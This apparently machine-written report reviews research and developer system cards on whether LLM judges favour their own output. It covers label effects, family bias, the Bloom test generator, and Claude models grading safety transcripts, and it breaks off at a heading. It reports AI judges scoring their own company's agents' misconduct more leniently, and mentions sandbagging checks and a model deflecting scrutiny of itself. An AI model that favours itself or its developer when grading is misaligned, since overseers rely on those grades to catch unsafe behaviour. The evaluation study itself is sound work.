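# Do deployed AI models favour their own output? What a blinded, preregistered replication would require

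## What self-preference is and what a rigorous test has to separate

Companies and researchers now use large language models (LLMs) to grade text as well as to write it. The model that scores, ranks or chooses is called the judge, and the model that wrote the text is the author model. Sometimes the two are the same, and since 2023 a series of studies has reported that judges then grade generously. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. It is difficult to measure mainly because a judge may rank its own answer first when that answer is in fact the best.

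### How a model judges, and where the verdicts go

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of judging that are still standard. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and gives a score. Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the prompt, which helps a good deal where the judge is weak. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the plain prompt and in 3 of 20 when given the solution. Adding up verdicts or scores produces a ranking of many models.

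Pairwise judging has a well-known defect called position bias, in which the verdict depends on which answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a panel of open-weight judges (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that 55.4% of pairs changed winner with the order. Counting those pairs as ties removed the position bias, but also removed any real preference the judge had between the answers.

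Judges are popular mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Public benchmarks such as AlpacaEval therefore rank chat models by a judge's verdicts. Developers also use a judge's scores in place of human approval when training another model, or the same one, to score higher. In safety testing, a judge reads a record of what a model did and assigns an autorater label, which is a label of quality or behaviour that comes from a model instead of a person or a deterministic checker.

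The harm a biased judge does depends on where it is used. On a leaderboard, it may put the wrong model on top. In training, the error can compound because the model learns from the inflated scores it gave itself. A shift in scores need not matter if nobody's choice depends on it, so it helps to separate score changes from decision-linked outcomes, which are measured changes in what a person or system chooses, such as a job candidate, a model or a code change.

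### A short history

Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they could not determine from their data whether the bias existed. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) then linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text. Later researchers have disputed how much of this early effect was bias.

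Panickssery and colleagues used "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and judged the text, and did not claim that the model has any notion of itself. This report uses the word in the same way.

### Why a raw count proves nothing

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own on 70. A checker establishes that the judge's answers were better on 70 questions and worse on 30. Three very different judges could have produced these matching totals.

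| | Picks its own answer where that is better (of 70) | Picks its own answer where that is worse (of 30) | Total picks of its own answer | Picks another model's equally poor answer (same 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Judge B | 55 | 15 | 70 | 15 |
| Judge C | 55 | 15 | 70 | 6 |

Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair their own and the other a rival's. Each judge's own answer is better in 70 pairs, and each judge picks its own answer 70 times. Judge A makes no mistakes. Judge B makes 30, including picking its own answer in 15 of the 30 pairs where it is worse. When those 30 worse answers are replaced with equally poor ones from another model, against the same rival answers, B still picks 15 of them, so authorship plays no part in its mistakes. Judge C also picks 15 of its own worse answers, but only 6 of the replacements.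 The difference of 9 in 30, or 30 percentage points, is C's excess self-preference, which measures how much more often a judge picks its own inferior answer than an equally inferior answer by another model. A judge picking its own answer 70% of the time is therefore no evidence of bias or fairness, even if its answers are better exactly 70% of the time.

### Four things inside one number

A high self-vote rate can come from better answers, from errors on hard questions, from a preference for a familiar style, or from a reaction to a stated author.

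A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better, and this often explains much of its self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which concerns judges that handle images as well as text, raises this objection to an earlier design. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on maths, factual and coding questions, where a program can check the answer. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly justified. On maths questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, large models from the Qwen and Llama families were right more than 95% of the time when they picked their own.

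When its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, the largest Qwen judge still chose its own 86% of the time. Self-preference may not explain all of these votes, because a model often misjudges the same questions it answers incorrectly. If it cannot solve a problem, it may be unable to tell which solution works, and it would sometimes choose the same wrong answer even if another model had written it.

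Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) designed their test in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* to address this objection. They replaced the judge's failed answer with another model's failed answer to the same question and measured the difference in the judge's vote probability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 percentage points above the control. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 62.0% and 19.3 points, so bias remained in that model. Across reruns of four earlier lines of work, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

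On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, the effect even reversed, with GPT-4 voting for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior summaries. However, the "inferior" labels came from GPT-5, and a model's labels contain errors. Two wrong answers can also be wrong to different degrees. Roytburg and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only identical wrong answers, which gave consistent results with wider error margins. They do not deny that self-preference exists, but they claim that most of what earlier designs counted as self-preference was something else.

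Familiar style is harder to classify. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and text that resembles its own output gets higher probabilities. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave text from their own model family roughly twice the probability per token (a word or a piece of one) that they gave to other text. When the researchers controlled for this predictability, the statistical weight of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. They note that this drop is a correlation, since whatever makes a text predictable may also make it good.

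Familiarity does not fully explain self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. In the most predictable quarter, a ratio that should be 1 without self-preference was 1.48 on a coding benchmark, though only 1.03 on a medical one. A preference for familiar style still counts as self-preference under the definition above, because it raises the verdict beyond what quality warrants. But it does not require the judge to recognise its own output, and it would also favour another model that wrote the same way.

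The remaining component is the label effect, which is the change in a judge's verdict when the output stays the same and only the name of its stated author changes. Even meaningless labels can affect judges; Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1 tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". Real model names can have a large effect. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on one set of summaries, GPT-4's preference followed the label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can push verdicts either way. A judge may show a strong label effect and no self-preference on unlabelled text, or the reverse.

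### The exact model and its family

Developers release models in families that share design and training data, such as a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. Favouring output from another model in the family is a different finding from favouring one's own. Family preference matters in practice because a common precaution against self-preference is to use an outside judge, meaning a model other than the one being judged. If both models come from the same company, family preference may remain. A cross-provider judge is an outside judge from a different company.

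Awuni and colleagues isolated family preference by never showing a judge its own text. Models from four families judged one another's answers. The obvious measure of bias, how much more a judge supported its own family's answers than the rest, mostly reflected the quality of those answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak, so Qwen looked strongly biased on this measure and Yi looked neutral.

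The better comparison keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497 of the available support, which is just under half but still 7.6 percentage points more than the 0.421 the other three judges gave the same answers. The lift for Qwen was also 7.6 points, with 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 from the others. The lift was positive in all four families and smallest for Llama, at 3.4 points.

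Researchers have not settled whether every model family favours its own members. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) estimated self-preference and family preference separately. They found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to other models in their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, so a result for one model is weak evidence about others in its family.

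### Four safeguards

An anchor is an independent standard of quality that a study compares with the judge's verdict to guard against mistaking merit for favouritism. It can be a deterministic checker (such as a test suite that runs the code), a group of human raters, or other models. The less accurate the anchor, the less protection it gives. Awuni and colleagues kept the labels of two human annotators, who agreed on 266 of 400 pairs, so their anchor may miss some differences in quality.

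Blinding comes from medicine, where it can mean that the person measuring the outcome does not know which patients received the treatment. This helps prevent the assessor's expectations from biasing the measurement. Blinding matters most when measuring the outcome requires judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of research on trial methods, found exaggerated treatment effects when unblinded assessors rated subjective outcomes, but a negligible influence of assessor blinding when it pooled subjective and objective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* supports this, mostly with low certainty.

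Blind evaluation by a model judge means that nothing in the prompt states who wrote the output. This removes the effect of labels but leaves the style unchanged. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 could identify its own unlabelled summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Rewriting the text to hide its style may also change its quality. Researchers therefore have to report exactly what they hid. Medical trials often don't report this well. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 recent trials reported blinded assessors, but 39% of the trials gave too little detail on how the blinding worked.

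Preregistration is a public, time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, design and planned analysis that researchers make before collecting data. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* also calls on them to report every planned analysis. Preregistration guards against researchers choosing, perhaps without noticing, the analysis that gives the most striking answer. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, notes that published outcomes often differ from the registered ones, frequently in favour of statistically significant results.

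Studies of model judges leave room for many such choices. Awuni and colleagues analysed their data in 72 defensible ways, varying the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judge. Every estimate of family preference was positive, but they ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 percentage points, so an analyst who chose a method after seeing the results could have reported either figure. To limit this freedom, the team set aside about a third of the prompts for confirmation before the analysis. Those prompts gave an estimate of 6.2 points, compared with 6.7 overall.

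Replication guards against building on a result that was an accident of one dataset, prompt or model. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, argue that a study replicates an earlier claim only if any outcome would count as evidence about it, so a positive result must raise confidence in the claim and a negative one must lower it. They reject the more common definition of replication as repeating a procedure to see whether the result recurs. They also distinguish replication, which needs new data, from running the same analysis or a different one on the old data.

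This condition is hard to meet here because the models change so quickly. Most of the evidence above concerns bare models of earlier generations. A deployed system is the whole product that people use, including the model version, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tools, routing between models, and filters. If a test on such a system found no self-preference, defenders of the earlier findings could answer that the new product is different. By Nosek and Errington's standard, the test would then have measured how far the claim generalises, without replicating it. For the test to count as a replication, researchers would have to state in advance which earlier claim should hold for the new system and what result would count against that claim.

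## Developers' tests on released models: invented scenarios scored by other models

AI companies test a model before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has included self-preference tests in several of its cards. These tests are useful because they cover models the public went on to use, not only small or outdated ones. But people or models at Anthropic invented the test scenarios and told the model being tested who had written what. In several of the tests, another Claude model scored the result.

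### Poems and benchmark scores under changing names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives two reasons for measuring self-preference. The bias could distort evaluations that use a model as judge, and it could be an early sign of subtler biases that nobody has tested for. The card treats self-preference as something a model does knowingly, which would exclude an unwitting preference for familiar style.

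The test had two versions. In one, Claude saw the benchmark scores of several leading AI models and had to choose the best model. In the other, it saw several poems, each attributed to a different AI model, and had to choose its favourite. The researchers moved the names around, so the same poem appeared under Claude's name in one prompt and under a rival's name in another. They also ran control prompts with code names in place of the real names, so Claude could not tell which option was supposed to be its own. They measured how much the probability of choosing an option increased when Claude was told that the option was its own.

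This design needs no anchor because rotating the names cancels out differences in quality. Suppose researchers rotate the names on four poems until each poem has carried each name equally often. With code names, the poem in Claude's slot wins 25% of the time on average, because each poem fills that slot equally often. If the poem in that slot wins 40% of the time once it carries Claude's real name, the name has added 15 percentage points.

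The test therefore measures the effect of a label and cannot show whether Claude would favour an unlabelled poem that it had actually written.

On the poems, all four Claude models in the test were significantly more likely to choose the one with their own name, and Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased. On the benchmark scores, Sonnet 4 was much more likely to choose itself, Sonnet 4.5 was slightly more likely to, and Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were biased against themselves. Whether Sonnet 4.5 was also the least biased on this version depends on whether a bias against oneself counts. The card charts the sizes of these effects but gives no figures in its text.

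The code names hide a model's reputation as well as its authorship, which is a problem mostly for the benchmark version. If Claude's training data described an earlier Claude model as good at coding, Claude may rate that model above its listed scores, as another company's model might after training on the same descriptions. Showing the same named options to models from other companies would help test this. If they favoured the option labelled "Claude" just as much, reputation would be the better explanation. Anthropic reports the test for Claude models only.

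The same card describes a looser search for subtle biases, in which an automated investigator held conversations with Sonnet 4.5 based on 31 sets of instructions. When fictional users asked whether they should use Sonnet 4.5 or another model, it slightly favoured itself, even where the other model had marginally better figures. In one case, the investigator told Sonnet 4.5 that it was Claude Sonnet 4 and showed it invented figures in which a competitor beat the older Claude Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 4.5 recommended the competitor, but added that the user should consider more modern Claude models such as Sonnet 4. Anthropic called these biases minor. The advice to consider Sonnet 4 may have been good, since newer models usually are better, and the investigator had supplied no figures for Sonnet 4 that could settle the question.

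### Bloom: a tool that writes its own tests

Writing such tests by hand is slow. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), published on Anthropic's research blog in December 2025, introduced an open-source tool that automates most of the work. A researcher supplies a "seed", a file containing a description of the behaviour to look for, the settings and, optionally, example conversations. Language models then do the rest in four stages.

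1. **Understanding.** A model reads the seed and writes an account of the behaviour, including how it might show itself and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. Each scenario specifies the situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the model under test, which Bloom calls the target.
3. **Rollout.** A model acts out each scenario with the target. It writes the opening message, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use.
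4. **Judgment.** A model reads the transcript and scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the target showed the behaviour. Another model then summarises the whole set.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models from several companies for four behaviours, including self-preference. For each model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 scenarios. The "elicitation rate" is the share of scenarios that scored 7 or more, the threshold for counting the behaviour as present. They used Claude Opus 4.1 at every stage. In a typical self-preference scenario, the target was shown several abstracts of about equal quality for a research paper, told that it had written one of them, and asked to choose the best.

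In its announcement of the tool, Anthropic gives a rate of 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.5 and rates between 0.53 and 0.61 for most of OpenAI's GPT models. With 300 scenarios per model, luck alone would rarely produce a gap of 10 percentage points, but it is harder to determine what the gap consists of.

The researchers also ran a smaller case study on the four Claude models from the system card, with three suites of 50 scenarios each. They seeded Bloom with four example conversations that imitated the card's test, and they report that the tool reproduced the card's ranking, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. This ranking fits the poem version best, because in the benchmark version the two Opus models were biased against themselves. The check is fairly weak, since the same company tested the same four models with scenarios patterned on its own earlier test. The agreement shows mainly that the result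 did not depend on the exact wording of the original prompts.

### What the scenarios leave out

Opus 4.1 made up the abstracts, poems or code samples in these scenarios and attributed one of them to the target, so no target judged anything it had really written. When the researchers left out the example conversations, Opus 4.1 tended to write a different kind of scenario. For instance, it might write three Python programs that did the same job, one of them in a style typical of Claude, and ask the target to rank them. This comes closer to testing whether a model favours a familiar style, but the style is one Claude model's impression of how Claude writes. A target could show no preference for such imitations and still favour its real output, or the reverse.

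Bloom also has no counterpart to the card's code-name control. In the case study, Gupta and colleagues counted every choice of the target's own option as self-preference, whatever reason the target gave. If the options were equally good, a target that ignored the labels would still choose the option labelled as its own in about half of scenarios with two options and a third of those with three. A rate such as 0.43 could therefore be above or below chance, depending on how many options the scenarios offered.

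The researchers did not vary the order of the options or shuffle the labels in the case study, because they reasoned that any effect of order should be the same in all experiments. This is reasonable if all models react to order alike, but Zheng and colleagues found that models differed greatly in how often changing the order changed the verdict. Differences between models in Bloom's rates could therefore partly reflect differences in position bias.

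Two targets also don't answer the same questions, because Bloom generates new scenarios on each run and the model that acts them out adapts to what the target says. Gupta and colleagues advise against using the tool's automatic generation for tests that must change exactly one word between two cases, as a test of author labels must. Bloom has a setting for fixed, single-question prompts, which would let a researcher hold everything constant except the name.

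The choice of model at each stage also matters. In a separate experiment, several models acted out the same written scenarios with a target instructed to become more and more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 acted them out, the cheerful target scored on average only about 1 point higher than an ordinary model. With the other models, the gap was about 6 points. A low rate in Bloom can therefore mean either that the target rarely shows the behaviour or that the model running the conversation was bad at drawing it out.

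### When a lower rate means fewer verdicts

Claude Sonnet 4's rate of self-preference fell as Gupta and colleagues allowed it more reasoning effort, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. The transcripts showed that Sonnet 4 had begun to identify the conflict of interest and decline to judge its own entry, rather than spread its choices more evenly over the options. The drop therefore does not necessarily show that more reasoning makes a model fairer.

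Invented numbers show how much difference this can make. Both targets below see 100 scenarios with three options.

| | Declines to judge | Chooses its own option | Chooses another option | Rate in Bloom | Share of actual verdicts for its own option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Target B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 30% | 60% |

Target B favours itself half as often as Target A overall, but just as often when it reaches a verdict. The difference comes from its refusals to judge. Target B might still be the better model to have, because declining to judge a competition in which one has a stake is good behaviour in an obvious sense. But an automated evaluation needs a verdict on every item, so the operator will probably have to rephrase the prompt until the model gives one. Target B also has to be told which entry is its own before it can step aside, and most automated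 grading prompts name no author, so its refusals offer little protection there. A study that compares models should report refusals separately from choices.

### How stable was the ranking?

Gupta and colleagues varied three settings to see whether the ranking of the four Claude models would change. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement.

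| What the researchers varied | Settings | Kendall's W | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of example conversations | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Maximum length of the conversation | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning effort of the evaluator | four levels | 0.38 | 0.21 |

The last row is troubling. If the measured bias depended only on the targets, their order should stay the same whatever reasoning effort the evaluator uses to write and score the scenarios. Instead, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 changed places considerably. A p-value of 0.21 means that random rankings would agree at least this well about one time in five. But with only four models and four effort levels, the test has little power, so this result doesn't show that the order was random either.

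Sonnet 4.5's rank was more stable than the others'. Anthropic writes that it showed the least bias however the researchers set these options, while the technical report says that it ranked last for bias in "nearly all" configurations. The second wording fits the statistics better. If one of four models ranks last every time, W cannot fall below 0.6, however the other three are ordered. The values for examples and conversation length are just above that limit. The value for evaluator effort is well below it, so some other model must have scored as low as Sonnet 4.5, or lower, at one or more levels of effort. This assumes one ranking per level, as the published p-value implies. The finding that Sonnet 4.5 usually scored lowest is still fairly solid, and is the strongest comparative result in the case study. There is much less reason to trust the order of the other three.

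### Does the evaluator see what is there?

Nobody knows the true rate of self-preference in a released model, so the researchers validated Bloom on models in which they had planted a behaviour. They wrote system prompts that gave a Claude model one of ten quirks, such as flattery or a habit of defending inanimate objects. They hid these prompts from the model that scored the transcripts, then compared the scores with those for the same Claude model without the quirk. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten quirks, without using example conversations.

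The one failure was self-promotion, the quirk closest to self-preference. With example conversations, Anthropic's chart shows a rate of about 65% for the ordinary model and 57% for the model instructed to promote itself. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model did promote itself that often, so there was no gap for the tool to detect. They may well be right, but the figures would look the same if the evaluator overcounted self-promotion in both models. Because the comparison could validate the tool only where a gap existed, the test with planted quirks doesn't show whether the tool measures self-promotion accurately.

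For the other check, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, a measure of how similarly two scorers rank the transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75, GPT-5 0.47 and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini 0.27. Opus 4.1 and the researchers agreed most at the two ends of the scale. This is reassuring because the rate depends on whether a score reaches 7, not on fine distinctions in the middle.

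The figure of 0.86 warrants caution for several reasons. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts each, so the check provides very little evidence about self-preference in particular. A correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall. An evaluator that marked every transcript one point too low would still correlate perfectly, but it would miss every transcript that deserved exactly 7. Gupta and colleagues also note that they had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Part of the lead over GPT-5 may come from that tuning.

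### A Claude model in charge of testing Claude

In the four-model case study, Opus 4.1 was both evaluator and target. In the 16-model comparison, it scored its own developer's models against those of competitors. The researchers identified the target model to it each time, because an evaluator needs that information to judge whether a model has favoured itself. But identifying the target could also let any leniency towards Claude bias the results.

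It is hard to say how large that leniency might be. The evaluator has little room for favouritism when a scenario ends with a plain choice, because the target either picked its own option or did not. There is more room when the target hedges, praises two options or changes its answer. The evaluator also writes the scenarios, which may suit some targets better than others. Using an evaluator from another company would remove the worry about favouritism, but that evaluator might be less accurate. On the 40 hand-scored transcripts, GPT-5 agreed with the humans much less than Opus 4.1 did, although better instructions might have improved its scoring. The direct way to check for leniency is to have judges from several companies score the same transcripts and see whether each scores its own company's models more leniently.

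Bloom's weaknesses all concern measurement, where the exact number matters. It is still well suited to discovering where a bias might lie and which settings affect it, because it can write hundreds of new scenarios on demand. New scenarios are also less likely to be in a model's training data. The researchers needed only a few days to design, refine and generate test suites for all four behaviours. By comparison, the brand-bias part of the DarkBench benchmark, one of the few public tests of a related bias, has 110 prompts that ask for comparisons between AI companies and their products.

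### The transcript test in later system cards

In 2026, Anthropic moved to a test closer to how it uses Claude. The company often has a Claude model read records of what another Claude model did and report anything unsafe. The first model might judge the other too leniently if it recognises it as the same model or a related one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a self-preference evaluation among its targeted tests, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published later the same month, describes the method.

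The researchers took artificial transcripts in which an AI agent carries out a task with software tools. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The model under test scored how safely the agent had behaved. In the prompt, the researchers attributed the transcript to either Claude or another leading model, and they measured bias as how much more lenient the score was under Claude's name. A completely biased judge could show a difference of 10 points.

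Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially when the system prompt identified them as Claude. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the four test variants. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic repeats these results and adds that an earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The text of the card includes no separate figure for the finished version.

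Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four models on the poems and usually the least biased in Bloom, but it was among the more biased models when it graded transcripts. The two results do not contradict each other, because the comparison groups differ, but they make it doubtful that a model has the same level of self-preference when choosing poems as when judging safety. A developer that wants to use a model as a safety judge would have to test it on that task.

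The transcript test is a cleaner experiment than Bloom because only the stated author changes. But according to the Mythos Preview card, a "Haiku-class" model produced the transcripts, and Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. If so, a Claude model wrote every transcript, including those labelled with a competitor's name. A judge that recognised the Claude style might disregard the label, which would make the measured difference too small. The test also cannot detect whether a judge favours its own unlabelled work, because Anthropic made sure that no model under test had written the transcripts. It did this to avoid accidentally measuring a model's ability to recognise its own work.

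An average shift of 0.2 points is negligible for many purposes, but it may be concentrated in a minority of transcripts. If the judge gives whole-number scores, it could mean that one transcript in five gets a full extra point. Harmless transcripts probably score near the top of the scale whatever name they carry, so most of the leniency would have to fall on transcripts containing misconduct, which a safety judge is meant to catch. The text of the cards doesn't break down where the leniency falls.

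### Where the scores are used

The Sonnet 4.6 card also describes a case of one Claude model grading another, the use that the test is meant to protect. To check whether Sonnet 4.6 had deliberately done badly on tests of dangerous abilities (known as sandbagging), the researchers drew 1,000 transcripts of those tests from several versions of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for signs of refusal, deliberate errors and low effort. A researcher then reviewed Sonnet 4.5's response wherever it had given a sandbagging score above zero or a score of at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. Anthropic reports finding no explicit sandbagging.

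Human review guards against false alarms but not against leniency, because a low score from a lenient judge triggers no review. The judge, Sonnet 4.5, is one of the two models that showed favouritism towards Claude in another test on the same card. That doesn't show that it missed anything here, since the threshold for review was very low and the favouritism in the other test was strongest when the prompt reminded the judge that it was Claude. Readers can't estimate the number of misses, but having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed would provide an estimate.

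In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi relays an objection from the forecaster Peter Wildeford that Opus 4.6 or other Claude models did too much of the evaluation of Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's admission that, under time pressure, it used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model. The essay also credits Anthropic with more openness than any other leading lab, without which nobody could make the criticism. Neither objection is evidence that a score was wrong. Debugging also carries a different risk from lenient grading, since a bug that the model overlooks can distort a result even if no judge is biased.

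Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, no longer lists the separate test in its table of contents. It explains that it reports fewer individual evaluations because Sonnet 5 is less capable than the company's best models. It still includes a score for "self-serving bias" from a broad automated audit, in which an investigator model held about 2,900 sessions with Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview scored each session on several dozen qualities. Self-serving bias covers any unprompted treatment that favours the model or its developer, which is much broader than biased judging. In the audit of Sonnet 4.6, for example, the model generally complied when asked for a story about a popular AI system that discriminates, but when the system was a Claude model, it often refused or had the investigation find no bias.

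Such an audit can reveal a bias that nobody thought to look for, but it measures bias poorly. The judge scores every session on nearly every quality, so even a conversation about personal finances gets a score for self-serving bias, and most sessions give the model no chance to show it. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and often mean little in absolute terms. The average could be low even if the model strongly favoured its own work in the few sessions where it had to judge it.

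For comparisons with other companies' models, the Sonnet 4.6 card uses a better arrangement. Three models from different providers score each transcript in Petri, an open-source audit tool, and the researchers average the scores. If the Claude judge on such a panel scored Claude 0.6 points too favourably, the average would change by only 0.2. Companies with a judge on the panel would still have a small advantage over companies without one. To measure it, readers would need each judge's scores separately, to check whether each judge rates its own company's models more favourably than the other two judges do.

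## Tests with objectively checkable answers

In Bloom, one language model generated the scenarios and another rated how strongly the target favoured itself. On some tasks, a program can check the answers instead, by comparing the final number of a maths solution or the letter chosen in a multiple-choice question with the known answer, or by running code against a set of tests. Researchers can then tell which of a judge's votes for itself were deserved without relying on anyone's opinion.

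### Deserved and undeserved votes

When a judge compares its own answer with an opponent's, the pair is informative only if exactly one answer is correct. If both are correct or both are wrong, checking them gives no reason to prefer either. If only one is correct, the judge should pick it, so a vote for its own answer is deserved if that answer is correct and undeserved if it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues counted such votes for 11 open-weight judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, because a judge compared only with weak models would more often be right to prefer its own answer. The questions came from MATH500 (500 maths problems), MMLU (1,000 questions chosen at random) and MBPP+ (short Python exercises). The judges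 saw each pair of answers in both orders, were not told which model wrote which answer, and could declare a tie.

Models that answered more questions correctly also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on code. The table shows results for a strong and a weak judge, averaged over the seven opponents.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own answer, all questions | Share of its own picks that were right, where one answer was correct | Picks its own answer where only the opponent's was correct |
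|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 55.2% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 52.5% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Code | 30.7% | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 12.4% | 76.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 22.9% | 61.2% | 48.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Code | 7.7% | 48.5% | 65.4% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models vote for their own mistakes more often than weak models do. The last column supports this on maths and MMLU. The trend is weak on code, where Llama 3.1 8B has a slightly higher rate than the much larger Qwen model.

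The 86.2% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average of seven rates. Qwen2.5 72B scored 100% against five opponents, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. Against the weak Mistral 7B, it judged 98.8% of the informative pairs correctly. Even if all 500 problems had been informative, it would have made only six mistakes. The 100% against Mistral 7B is therefore based on at most six cases, but it counts as much in the average as the rate against GPT-4o.

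The columns also seem to follow different counting rules. Qwen2.5 3B picked its own answer over GPT-4o's on six of the 500 maths problems (1.2%). Its reported rate where only GPT-4o was correct is 36.3%, but no fraction with a numerator of six or less rounds to 36.3%. The rates in the last column probably leave out ties. If so, part of the contrast the paper stresses, between 55% and 86%, comes from how the picks were counted rather than from the judge's behaviour.

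Whether a preference is undeserved also depends on the judge's instructions. For maths and MMLU, the judges had to compare the "quality" of the answers, and the prompt did not mention correctness. A judge that preferred a clear explanation with a wrong result to a bare correct result would arguably have followed its instructions. For code, the prompt did include accuracy.

### The arithmetic of net bias

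Roytburg and colleagues show how the two kinds of vote combine. Let *A* be the judge's accuracy, here the share of pairs in which its own answer is the better one. Let *D* be the deserved rate, the average probability that it votes for its own answer in those pairs, and *U* the undeserved rate, the same probability in the remaining pairs. Its total rate of voting for itself is then *A* × *D* + (1 − *A*) × *U*. A judge without errors would vote for itself at exactly the rate *A*, so net bias is the difference between the two:

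bias = (1 − *A*) × *U* − *A* × (1 − *D*)

The first term is the share of pairs in which the judge voted for itself when it shouldn't have, and the second is the share in which it failed to vote for itself when it should have. If *A* is 0.60, *U* is 0.45 and *D* is 0.85, the first term is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, the second is 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.09, and the net bias is the difference, 0.09. In 100 pairs, this judge votes for itself 69 times when it should do so 60 times.

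If the deserved rate drops to 0.70, unrecognised merit rises to 0.18 and net bias is zero. But the judge still casts 18 undeserved votes per 100 pairs, so a net bias of zero doesn't show that a judge is fair. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on *U*, which corresponds to the last column of the table above.

Their deserved rate differs from the figure that Chen and colleagues report for deserved votes. In the first example, the judge votes for its own answer in 51 of the 60 cases where that answer is better, a deserved rate of 85%. Chen and colleagues would divide those 51 votes by all 69 votes the judge cast for its own answers and get 74%.

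### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

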